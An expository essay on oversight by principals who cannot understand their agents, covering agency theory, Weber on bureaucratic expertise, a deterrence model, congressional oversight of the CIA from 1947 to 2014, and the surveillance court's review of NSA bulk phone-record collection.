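# Historical cases of principals governing systems they could not understand

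## What control means when the principal does not understand the system

A principal is a person or body that authorizes another person or body, the agent, to work on its behalf. Examples of principals and their agents are shareholders and managers, patients and surgeons, parliaments and central banks, and legislatures and intelligence services. Principals delegate because the agent can do something they cannot do or have no time for, and this also makes the agent hard to govern. Legislators fund spying operations they could not run, directors approve trading positions they could not price, and patients consent to surgery without being able to check that they need it.

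A principal has real control if its decision changes what the agent does when the two disagree. If the outcome would be the same without the principal's approval, control is a ritual, even though both sides keep up the forms. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a paper on supervising AI systems, Manheim and Homewood (2025) borrow a similar definition from writing on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They also repeat a warning from the field of AI supervision that human sign-off can become an "empty procedural shell".

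Economists and political scientists began to formalise the relation in the early 1970s. *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025), a review of that work, describes two standard problems. Before hiring, the principal cannot tell a good agent from a bad one, so it relies on trial periods, references and credentials that are hard to fake. After hiring, the principal cannot see everything the agent does, so it can watch the agent's conduct through rules, audits and close supervision, or it can pay for results. Watching works better where the principal can observe the work and the results are slow to appear or depend heavily on luck. Paying for results works better where they are cheap to measure. Neither removes the problem entirely. The principal pays for monitoring, the agent pays to give assurances, and some loss remains.

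A principal who oversees spies, central bankers, derivatives traders or surgeons may not know what to do with the missing facts that an audit or a disclosure rule supplies. Agency theorists generally treat information as something a principal can buy, and assume that the principal will know how to use it.

### Secrecy, missing facts and missing understanding

A principal may not understand an agent's work for several reasons. Secrecy means that someone deliberately withholds the facts. Information asymmetry is broader and includes any case in which the agent knows facts that the principal lacks but could understand if told. Incomprehension means that the principal could not judge the agent's work even with all the facts.

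Suppose a parliamentary committee wants to know whether a surveillance programme keeps to the law. If the service classifies the programme's rules and shows the committee nothing, the obstacle is secrecy. If the service would disclose the number of intercepted calls but no member has thought to ask for it, the obstacle is an ordinary information asymmetry, which the committee can fix by asking. If the service discloses everything, including the computer code that selects the calls, members who cannot read the code are hardly better placed than before. They can ask officials at a hearing whether the code works as it should, but then they are taking the service's word for what they meant to check.

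A security clearance may get the committee past secrecy, and a right to see files may fix an information asymmetry. If the committee cannot understand what it sees, it needs someone who can read the code, preferably an independent expert, meaning someone who understands the agent's work and does not depend on the agent for a job or promotion. In practice these problems occur together, and secrecy makes incomprehension worse by keeping out people who could explain the material.

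Voters have the same trouble with politicians. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, doubt that many citizens have time to research a legislator's voting record, or that many who did could tell whether a given law had left them better off. More disclosure can even do harm. In models they survey, a politician whose actions are visible but whose results are slow to appear or hard to see has a reason to pander by taking a popular step that the politician knows may do no good.

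### Weber's amateur and the trained official

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account in *Bureaucracy*, early in the twentieth century. Next to a trained official, Weber wrote, the political master is always "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is an electorate with the power of referendum, a parliament that can dismiss the government, or a hereditary king. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was weaker against the officials than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch depended on them for information, while the constitutional king could at least hear public criticism of them.

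Weber's 1918 pamphlet on the German parliament, the Reichstag, included in his *Political Writings*, is more exact about where officials get their power. It comes from specialist knowledge, which they gain through training, and from official information, the concrete facts they learn through their posts. The Reichstag had no right to demand files, inspect offices, or have experts cross-examine officials under oath. This condemned it "not just to amateurism, but also to ignorance". Amateurism here means incomprehension, and ignorance means information asymmetry. Officials made the ignorance worse by declaring their information secret, which Weber thought was ultimately a way to protect the administration from control.

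Haapala and Palonen (2025), in *The Political Value of Disputable Knowledge*, read Weber's pamphlet as matching a parliamentary tool to each obstacle: cross-examination and outside experts for specialist knowledge, access to documents for official information, and the threat of a committee of inquiry for secrets. Weber himself separates these less neatly, treating secrecy as a label that officials put on official information, and the right of inquiry as the way to reach both facts and technical considerations.

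Being indispensable does not settle who governs. If it conferred power, Weber observed, slaves would have held power in every economy that lived off their labour. Rulers could also restrain experts without mastering their subject. They set up councils in which experts kept one another in check, and a supply of candidates for promotion let a monarch replace inconvenient officials. Nor did Weber want parliament to do the officials' work. Training is indispensable for judging technical means; "setting political goals, however, is not a matter of expertise", so a legislature may still choose the goals even if it cannot follow the methods.

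A more recent model, by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, gives a reason to expect expert officials to have goals of their own. As summarised in Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), government pays less than private employers, so officials have little reason to acquire expertise unless it brings them discretion over policy. Only officials with strong views will accept that bargain. The legislature therefore gets either unskilled clerks who leave early or skilled officials with an agenda, but not the neutral experts it would prefer.

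### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much control legislators keep when they delegate to officials who know more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that expects officials to use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication, and another that thinks legislative oversight solves the problem.

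McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) made the optimists' best-known argument in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In what they called police-patrol oversight, the principal routinely inspects a sample of the agent's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, the principal sets up rules that let affected third parties examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it acts when they complain. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021), a handbook from the research service of the US Congress, gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm is the 2014 disclosure, by journalists and an inspector general, of long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and of deaths among those waiting.

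As Magazinnik lays out the argument, legislators want re-election, and patrols take time and turn up much that no constituent cares about. Alarms shift the work of watching onto interest groups and bring in grievances that legislators can claim credit for addressing. Legislators who seem to neglect oversight may therefore have firm control of the agencies, especially if officials behave well for fear of complaints.

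Alarms appeal to a principal who does not understand the work because someone else notices the problems. But the affected parties have to know that they are affected, and a person under covert surveillance usually does not. They also have interests of their own. Cameron and Gordon compare them to students, who complain to the professor when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low mark but never when the mark is unexpectedly high. If an official wrongly grants a benefit, the recipient will not raise an alarm. A complainant with extreme views may raise so many alarms that the principal stops listening.

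Telling a true alarm from a false one is a harder problem for the principal. In Cameron and Gordon's analysis of elections, a challenger's warnings about the incumbent can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls them fake and voters often disregard them. A principal who does not understand the system is the least likely to be able to verify a warning that easily.

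Even a true alarm needs someone to act on it, and Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far less about individual legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures meant to prompt them. Magazinnik also reports an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter that agencies often act first. The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle whether insured women would pay for contraception, and the health department later decided the question by rule.

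The evidence from Congress still leans towards the optimists. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein) finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, and *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin, 2023) finds that it is more frequent than scholars had supposed. Selin also treats oversight as partly symbolic, which is a good reason not to measure control by counting hearings.

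### Services the buyer cannot judge, and audits that do not help

Complaints and payment by results both depend on somebody noticing a bad result. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described services for which the customer cannot recognize a bad result even afterwards. If a surgeon removes a patient's appendix and the patient recovers, the recovery does not show that the operation was necessary, because a patient with a healthy appendix would also have recovered. Economists now call such services credence goods because the buyer takes their quality on trust. A seller who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair has an incentive to recommend unnecessary repairs.

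Neither of the standard contracts, which reward conduct or outcomes, works for credence goods, because the principal cannot judge the agent's conduct directly or infer its quality from the outcome. Intelligence work is partly like this, since a year without an attack may be due to good spying or to luck.

Principals who cannot judge a system themselves naturally send someone to check it. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how, from the 1980s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors there were often in no position to judge the work itself, so they looked at whether the organisation had systems for checking its own work. Organisations learned to produce records that auditors could examine, and the audits reassured people whether or not the work was good. Power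 did not claim that all audits are worthless. But an auditor may understand the work no better than the principal does, and in that case the auditor's approval adds nothing to the principal's own.

### A worked example of deterrence

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the checker's understanding. Let *g* be what the agent gains by deviating from the principal's wishes. The principal, or someone acting for it, inspects with probability *p*. An inspector who looks at a deviation recognises it as one with probability *d*, and the agent then pays a penalty *F*. An agent who weighs only gains and losses complies if

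*p* × *d* × *F* > *g*

Take a gain of 10 throughout.

| Inspection (*p*) | Recognition (*d*) | Penalty (*F*) | Expected penalty | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 16 | complies |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 200 | 6 | deviates |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 200 | 12 | complies |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 400 | 12 | complies |
| 1.0 | 0 | any | 0 | deviates |

With *p* at 0.1 and *F* at 200, the agent deviates only when *d* is below 0.5. Secrecy mostly lowers *p*, because inspectors never reach the material, while incomprehension lowers *d*. Within limits, a principal can make up for poor recognition by inspecting more often or punishing harder, as the third and fourth rows show, but neither helps once *d* reaches zero. An average value of *d* can mislead, because an agent who knows which deviations the inspectors miss will choose those, and for them *d* is close to zero however well the inspectors do on the rest.

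A principal cannot make up for a lack of understanding by punishing on suspicion. Suppose the inspector also condemns a compliant agent with probability *q*. Compliance then carries an expected penalty of *p* × *q* × *F*, and the condition becomes *p* × (*d* − *q*) × *F* > *g*. If the principal cannot tell good work from bad and punishes at random, *d* equals *q* and the left side is zero, so even the harshest penalty gives the agent no reason to comply.

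However, *d* has the same effect on the agent no matter whose knowledge it depends on. A legislature that understands nothing of the work can keep control if an independent expert recognises eight deviations in ten and the legislature acts on the expert's reports. Manheim and Homewood likewise call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and note that auditing a system's logs is effective only if the auditors can identify what happened. The expert's independence matters as much as skill, because an expert who hopes for a post with the agent may recognise a deviation and keep quiet, which deters the agent no more than failing to see it.

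The inequality applies only to agents who would deviate if they gained from it. Weber's ideal official needs no penalty, because he raises objections to a mistaken order and then carries it out as a point of honour.

### Four questions, and the trouble with approval rates

Four questions help to tell real control from ritual control in a particular case.

1. Who supplies the principal's information? A principal who hears only from the agent is in Frederick's position, whatever the law provides.
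2. What can the principal refuse or stop? A right to comment is not a right to refuse, and a right to refuse an entire budget may be too blunt to use against one programme. Weber thought that a parliament with only such blunt powers would be "fobbed off" with as little information as officials could manage.
3. How do errors come to light? A patrol, a complaint or an expert may find them, or nobody may until the damage is public.
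4. What then happens to the agent? If the answer is nothing, *F* is zero, and good inspectors only produce a better record of the deviations.

A high approval rate does not show whether a principal controls its agent, though observers often use it as a simpler measure, as critics of the US surveillance court do. Two committees could each approve 99 requests in 100 for different reasons. One signs whatever arrives, apart from the occasional incomplete form. The other understands what it reads, and the agent, knowing what the committee will refuse, abandons or rewrites thirty drafts for every hundred requests it submits. Weber saw the same effect in parliament's right of inquiry, a "rod of chastisement" whose mere existence makes officials account for themselves, so that parliament seldom has to use it.

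Clean inspection records are just as ambiguous. Inspectors find nothing when agents comply because *p* × *d* × *F* is well above *g*, and also when agents deviate as they please because *d* is zero. To tell the two committees apart, an investigator would have to look at the drafts that the agent withdrew or changed, and at what the agent did after a refusal. Slipping a deliberately flawed request in among the others would be a more direct test.

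## Congress and the CIA, 1947 to 2014

When Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, it kept the power to fund the agency, investigate it and rewrite its charter. For almost thirty years it left those powers to a few senior members, who seldom used them. Press reports of spying on Americans ended that arrangement in the mid-1970s, and Congress replaced it with permanent committees that had a legal right to information. The CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects after 2001 severely tested the new system.

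### A few senior members

In each house, the committees on armed services and appropriations ran small subcommittees to oversee the CIA. *The Agency and the Hill*, a CIA history by its former inspector general L. Britt Snider, describes how they worked. The chairmen of the full committees led the subcommittees, held their posts for many years, and in several cases sat on both committees at once. Each subcommittee had one or two staff members. The subcommittees usually kept no transcript, and because they had nowhere to store secrets, they gave documents and even their own notes back to the CIA. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951. The Senate Appropriations subcommittee met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. Representative Albin Norblad said in 1963 that his House subcommittee met for two hours a year and "accomplished virtually nothing", as Oleszek recounts in *A Perspective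 on Congress's Oversight Function* (2004).

Mike Mansfield, a first-term senator from Montana, wanted a joint committee, with its own professional staff, to oversee the CIA. In a Senate debate in April 1956, he asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the CIA's director had refused to answer the subcommittees' questions. Saltonstall replied that the senators were the reluctant ones, because they might hear "information which I personally would rather not have". Richard Russell, who chaired Armed Services, had already written that Congress must take some of the CIA's work on faith. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal by 59 votes to 27.

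In Snider's CIA history, the agency often appears more willing to talk than Congress was to listen. Walter Pforzheimer, its legislative counsel, recalled that members would not "sit still and listen", and a House staff member asked why the agency wanted more meetings when it always got its money. This account favors the CIA, which published it, but Saltonstall's remarks support it. But the agency also worked behind the scenes against every proposal for a stronger committee, and Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, stopped auditing it in 1962 because it would not give them meaningful access.

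Contact between the CIA and Congress increased, and agency officials met the subcommittees 34 times in 1965. Oleszek notes that recent scholarship has found more oversight in these years than members' own remarks suggest. But more meetings did not necessarily bring more control. In early 1961 the director, Allen Dulles, described the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs to two House subcommittees. Snider found a record of only one member of Congress, Senator William Fulbright, objecting in advance. The invasion went ahead and failed.

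Ten years later John Stennis, Russell's successor at Armed Services, privately warned the director, Richard Helms, that Congress might curtail the CIA's activities around the world unless the agency got out of its secret war in Laos. Helms then asked the Nixon administration for permission to end the programme. Stennis gave this warning in a year when the subcommittee held no meetings.

### The Church Committee

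In 1973 the CIA's new director, James Schlesinger, learned that the agency had unknowingly helped an organiser of the Watergate burglary, and ordered a search for anything else in its past that might cause trouble. The resulting 693-page compilation, the "Family Jewels", covered mail-opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on people without their knowledge, and dealings with organised crime over plans to kill Fidel Castro. Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, told four senior members of the armed services committees about it. Three of them accepted Colby's assurance that the activities had ended. The fourth, Representative Lucien Nedzi, read the compilation and took no further action. Nedzi said that year that, 26 years after the CIA was founded, the scope of real congressional oversight was still "unformed and uncertain".

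The *New York Times* printed much of the story on 22 December 1974. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho, and kept the leaders of the old subcommittees off it. Until the Watergate inquiry, committees with questions about the CIA had called in the director and listened to his answers. The Church Committee could subpoena witnesses and papers, and its staff of more than a hundred read files and questioned employees. By Snider's count for the CIA, the committee conducted over 800 interviews and held 126 formal hearings in 15 months, with 21 days in public. Colby mostly cooperated, against the advice of some colleagues, although the two sides fought repeatedly over access to documents.

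The Church Committee reported that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States and had been involved in at least eight plots against Castro. It also exposed the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King and the National Security Agency's interception of Americans' messages. Church had compared the CIA to a rogue elephant, but the final report rejected that description and found the agency generally responsive to the executive branch. Congress was the principal that had not known what the agency was doing. Walter Mondale and Gary Hart, who had served on the committee, wrote in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015) that much of the abuse had resulted from excessive secrecy. That seems right, since legislators need no special training to understand why opening citizens' mail is wrong.

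The parallel House inquiry, led by Otis Pike, examined whether the intelligence agencies had predicted world events well enough to justify their cost, a question that required expertise to answer. The inquiry ended in a dispute over secrets, and the House voted 246 to 124 to suppress its report. The Church Committee did not look deeply into the CIA's analysis or its foreign espionage. Congress therefore learned much more about whether the CIA had broken the law than about how well it did its job.

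### Findings, committees and the duty to inform

Congress passed the first reform, the Hughes-Ryan amendment, in December 1974, after disclosures about CIA operations in Chile and before the Church Committee existed. The amendment barred spending on a covert action unless the president found the operation important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. This kept the president from claiming ignorance of an operation and the committees from avoiding hearing about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), Congress repealed the amendment in 1991 when it gathered the rules on oversight into one statute. The new statute required the president to put the finding in writing.

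The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 added a court to approve wiretaps. In 1980 Congress required intelligence agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities still at the planning stage. The same law allowed the president, in extraordinary circumstances, to limit advance notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders.

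In 1976 Congress used these powers to cut off money for a covert operation in Angola, the first time it had ended one, according to Oleszek. The committees have no veto, but *Intelligence Oversight in Congress*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay by a former deputy staff director of the Senate committee, says agencies almost always drop or greatly change a covert action when the committees strongly object. This is an insider's impression, and the abandoned plans that would confirm it are secret.

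The system still relied on officials to be candid. When senators complained about operations in Central America, William Casey, director under President Reagan, told them, "If you don't ask the right questions, you won't get the right answers." After Congress prohibited aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1984, officials funded them with the profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

### What the CIA told Congress about its prisoners

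Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a serious threat. The order did not mention interrogation. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved ten coercive techniques for use on the agency's first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face until he feels he is drowning.

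The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the main source for what followed, states that the CIA first described the interrogation techniques to the committee's leaders in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. The chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information. The agency did not reply, and its staff noted in internal messages that Graham would leave the committee in January. Until 6 September 2006, when President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme, the CIA told only the committee's chairman and vice chairman about it. By then the agency had taken 117 of its 119 known detainees into custody.

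Members disagree about what they heard in those early briefings. Nancy Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, later said the briefers had told her the CIA was not using waterboarding. Porter Goss, the committee's Republican chairman, who attended the same briefing and later ran the CIA, said members had understood what the agency was doing. If Goss was right, the members' silence was closer to Saltonstall's than the Senate study suggests.

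One member, Pelosi's successor Jane Harman, did object. In February 2003 she wrote to the CIA's general counsel, questioning whether the White House had approved the practices as a matter of policy and urging the agency not to destroy its videotape of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation. The agency continued the programme and destroyed its interrogation tapes in 2005.

Senate staff later compared the CIA's statements to Congress, many of them from 2006 and 2007, with the agency's own records.

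| Subject | What the CIA told Congress | What Senate staff found in CIA records |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Fewer than 100 detainees, under a third of them subjected to the techniques | At least 119 detainees, at least 39 of them subjected to the techniques |
| Order of techniques | Interrogators began with the "least coercive technique possible" | Interrogators combined slaps, sleep deprivation and nudity, usually from soon after a detainee's arrival |
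| Results | The techniques produced intelligence that the CIA could not have got otherwise, and saved lives | All 20 of the most prominent examples were wrong in fundamental respects |
| Red Cross report of abuse | Director Michael Hayden testified that it contained numerous false allegations | The acting general counsel had written that the account did not sound far from reality |

Hayden also told a meeting of foreign ambassadors that every member of the committee was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program". By then, several senators had written to object to the program.

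Congress tried to restrict the programme after more members learned of it. About a year after the full committee's first briefing, House and Senate negotiators added a clause to the annual intelligence bill limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Both houses passed the bill in February 2008, and Bush vetoed it in March.

By that time the programme had largely collapsed for other reasons. Journalists had exposed the prisons, host countries had demanded that the CIA remove its detainees, and the courts had begun to intervene. Congress had also passed the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, a general law against cruel treatment. The act helped make the CIA temporarily suspend its interrogation techniques, which none of the briefed members had managed to do. The agency last used the techniques in November 2007.

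### Six million pages

The Senate inquiry began after another press report, in December 2007, that the CIA had destroyed its tapes of two prisoners' interrogations. Staff first read the written cables about the two prisoners. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full review, according to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* (2014). A small group of staff spent almost four years going through more than six million pages of cables, emails, briefing notes and contracts. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate that the full study ran to 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes (Congressional Record, 2014). That study remains secret, but the committee published its findings and a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014.

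The staff checked claims of success largely by comparing dates. When the CIA credited its techniques with a piece of information, the staff looked up when the agency had first obtained it and from whom. Sometimes the information had come from other sources, or the detainee had given it before interrogators used the techniques. In other cases, the success had nothing to do with detainees. Seven of the 39 people subjected to the techniques produced no intelligence reports.

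The treatment was also much harsher than Congress had heard. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported sleep deprivation of up to 180 hours and waterboarding that left Abu Zubaydah unresponsive. One man died, probably of cold, after guards left him half-naked and chained to a concrete floor. At least 26 of the 119 detainees did not meet the CIA's own legal standard for detention. Interrogators used the techniques on at least 17 people without approval from headquarters.

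Others who should have checked the programme had little more information than Congress did. Justice Department lawyers relied on the CIA's facts without verifying them. The CIA's inspector general heard nothing about it until a prisoner had died. Two contract psychologists, neither of whom had worked as an interrogator, designed the techniques, used them on detainees and judged whether those detainees were fit for more. Their company received $81 million. When the inspector general identified wrongdoing, senior officials twice overruled recommendations to hold someone accountable. The Justice Department closed its criminal inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone. With so few consequences, the penalty *F* in the deterrence inequality was close to zero.

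### The CIA's reply, the minority and the computers

In its reply of June 2013, the CIA conceded that it had been unprepared to run prisons, had managed them badly at first and had often failed to hold people to account. It denied deliberately misleading anyone and maintained that detainees had given valuable intelligence after interrogators used the techniques. One dispute, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Torture report* (2014), concerned Hassan Ghul, who supplied information about Osama bin Laden's courier. A CIA officer said that Ghul "sang like a Tweety Bird" before the harsh treatment began. The agency answered that Ghul gave more concrete information afterwards, but the Senate committee disputed this, citing CIA documents written at the time.

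Six Republicans on the committee signed a dissent of more than 100 pages. Document Afterlives lists them as Chambliss, Burr, Risch, Coats, Rubio and Coburn. California Insider's *Senate report condemns CIA torture methods* quotes their claim that a "flawed analytical methodology" had created the "false impression" that the CIA actively misled policymakers. They objected in particular that the staff had interviewed no CIA officials. The committee explained that a criminal investigation put potential witnesses in legal jeopardy, so the CIA would not compel them to appear. The staff instead used interviews that the inspector general and the agency's historians had already conducted. Republican staff had left the inquiry in 2009, and only one Republican joined the majority when the committee approved the study 9 to 6.

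Documents alone can rarely prove that an official meant to deceive, so the minority's objection to the lack of interviews is valid on that point. But it does little to weaken the count of detainees or the comparison of dates. If a detainee gave up a name on Monday and interrogators first used the techniques on Wednesday, interviews would not change that order.

The CIA had insisted that committee staff read its documents in a building it leased, on computers it supplied. In March 2014 Feinstein told the Senate that the agency had removed about 900 documents from the staff's system in 2010 and had recently searched the staff's network drive. The search concerned the "Panetta review", a set of internal CIA drafts that, she said, agreed with the study and contradicted parts of the CIA's official reply. According to Feinstein, the staff had found the drafts with the agency's search tool. CIA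 officials suspected that the staff had exploited a flaw in the system. The agency's acting general counsel, whose name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study, reported the staff to the Justice Department.

John Brennan, the director, at first denied that the CIA had hacked into the staff's computers. In July 2014 the inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files and that the criminal referral had no factual basis. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side, and a review board that Brennan had appointed recommended no punishment for the five.

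### Zegart's explanation

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, the political scientist Amy Zegart puts much of the blame for weak oversight on Congress. She argues that members know little about intelligence, the intelligence committees do not control the agencies' budgets, and voters do not reward anyone for fixing either problem.

Zegart's evidence on expertise is mostly about careers. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress of 2009–2010 had worked for an intelligence agency, while typically a third or more of the armed services committees' members had served in the military. Bob Graham estimated that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight-year term on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Senate abolished those term limits only in 2005, and the House still had them when she wrote. Between 1975 and 2008, 15 per cent of the Senate Intelligence Committee's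 members served ten years or more, half the rate on Armed Services. The Intelligence Committee's staff shrank from 40 to 34 between 1977 and 2007.

The intelligence committees authorise programmes, but the appropriations committees fund them. Each member of the Senate subcommittee that handles the intelligence budget was responsible for $33.5 billion of spending, ten times the load on members of most other subcommittees. An agency that loses an argument with the intelligence committee can therefore go to overworked appropriators. The Senate committee voted twice to end a satellite programme whose projected cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriators kept funding it. Members have little to gain from changing this because, as Hayden remarked to Zegart, nobody gets a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committee.

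The budget part of Zegart's explanation fits the years before 1975 poorly. Russell and several colleagues had decades of seniority and sat on both the authorising and the appropriating committees, so they had the combined power that later reformers wanted to give the intelligence committees. Yet they held few meetings and asked few questions. Stennis's warning over Laos suggests that such members could change the CIA's conduct when they chose to, so incentives seem to be the stronger part of the explanation.

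The Church Committee fits this reading. Its members were not specialists, but they had a large staff, and after the newspaper stories an investigation could win them attention. Church announced a run for president halfway through the investigation. After 2001, the incentives discouraged investigation. In her foreword to the study, Feinstein acknowledged that political leaders and the public had encouraged the CIA to do whatever it could, and that her own committee often pushed agencies to act quickly.

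Budget power helps explain why the 2008 ban failed. Congress attached the ban to the intelligence authorisation bill, but the CIA's money came through a separate defence appropriation that was already law. Bush could therefore veto the bill without risking the agency's funding.

Zegart also expects that oversight would improve little even if the executive branch told Congress everything, because members without expertise would not ask good questions. The detention case is evidence against this, at least on matters of law and basic decency. Congress voted to forbid the techniques even though its briefings had been late and inaccurate, and a small staff with access to the files refuted the CIA's main claims. However, the staff took years to examine one programme at one agency.

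### How much was incomprehension?

The CIA withheld or misstated facts about detention that legislators could have understood: how many prisoners there were, how long interrogators kept them awake and when a detainee first gave a name. Very little of the failure of oversight there came from incomprehension. Before 1975, the larger cause was that Saltonstall and his colleagues preferred not to ask, though secrecy hid the domestic spying even from them.

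Limited briefings can still keep members of Congress from understanding secret programmes by cutting them off from people who could help. In July 2003, after a briefing on a surveillance programme, John D. Rockefeller IV, then vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney. He described himself as "neither a technician nor an attorney" and said that, because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the activities, let alone endorse them.

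Lack of understanding matters more in routine work on budgets and technical systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, Mary Sturtevant, a Senate committee staff member, wrote in 1992 that arcane, often technical material kept all but the most persistent senators out of the details. About a dozen budget staff across both houses reviewed the work of tens of thousands of people and wrote most of the detailed recommendations.

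Many of the committees' professional staff once worked for the agencies. The former deputy staff director writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute considers this a strength because it earned the staff respect. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such staff may hope to return to their old employers, which would disqualify them as independent experts. Daniel Jones, who led the detention study, came from the FBI, so he knew the field but had not worked for the CIA.

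Even the experts could not determine whether coercing detainees had produced anything that ordinary questioning would not have. In 2005 the CIA asked two outsiders to review the programme. One admitted to lacking the expertise to judge the techniques but called the programme a "great success", relying heavily on information from its staff. The other concluded that there was no objective way to tell whether the techniques worked. The CIA assured Congress for years that they did, but in December 2014 Brennan called their effect "unknowable".

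## The surveillance court and the NSA's bulk collection, 2006 to 2026

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after the Church Committee's findings, to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Its eleven judges are federal trial judges whom the Chief Justice appoints for seven years, and they take turns hearing cases. For its first quarter-century, the court's work was much like a magistrate's review of search warrants, which any trial judge knows how to do. An official named a target and swore to facts showing that the target was probably an agent of a foreign power, and the judge decided whether those facts were sufficient. From 2004, the government also asked the court to approve whole systems for collecting records and messages in bulk, though a trial judge's career does not teach how to assess such systems.

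The court normally hears only the government. Targets do not know about the case, so they cannot object, and the court does not get the complaints from affected people, or "fire alarms", that political scientists recommend to busy legislators. Phone companies may challenge an order, but Judge Claire Eagan noted in 2013 that no company ordered to hand over bulk phone records had ever done so. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), Justice Department lawyers argued at the hearing for that year's renewal, staff from the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) testified under oath, and the court sealed the transcript at the government's request.

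### The phone-records order of 2006

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA, which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records on the president's authority alone. The government first asked the surveillance court to approve the programme in 2006. From 24 May of that year, large phone companies had to hand over daily records of apparently almost all domestic calls, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*. The records included the numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not names or what the callers said. The court renewed the order about every 90 days.

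The law required the records to be relevant to a terrorism investigation, but nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody was investigating. Judge Reggie Walton later wrote that this alone would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse the request. The court approved the collection because officials swore it was vital to national security and proposed strict limits on how the records could be used.

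The main limit was that an analyst could search the records using a phone number only if known facts gave rise to "a reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to a named terrorist organisation. Suspicion of an American could not rest solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009) reproduces the rule. From an approved number, the analyst could list every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, and then go one step further. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would reach more than 420,000 numbers, so the choice of the first number mattered a great deal.

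### The alert list

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day a computer compared the incoming phone records with the list and notified an analyst of any match. In August 2006, in its first report to the court, the NSA wrote that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion rule. It repeated this claim in later reports for more than two years. On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 per cent, had met the rule.

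The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, explained the error in a declaration attached to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The engineers had split the list in two. Numbers that met the rule could start an automatic search of the stored records, while the others only prompted an analyst to consider whether the rule could be met. The court's order referred to access to "archived data", which at the NSA meant records already in the analysts' database, so the staff who built the list thought the rule did not apply to records still coming in. An NSA lawyer who misunderstood how the list worked drafted the report and asked colleagues to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, although three managers and two lawyers who knew, or may have known, what was on the list were among those who received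 the reports. The totals were also wrong, because they came from a different table.

Alexander also admitted in the declaration that nobody at the NSA had "a complete technical understanding" of how the system fitted together. This is worse than the usual problem, in which the principal cannot follow an expert who does understand the system. At a hearing in August 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the 18-page report was accurate to the best of his knowledge, and the witness did. More questions of that kind would have drawn more wrong answers from witnesses who believed they were right.

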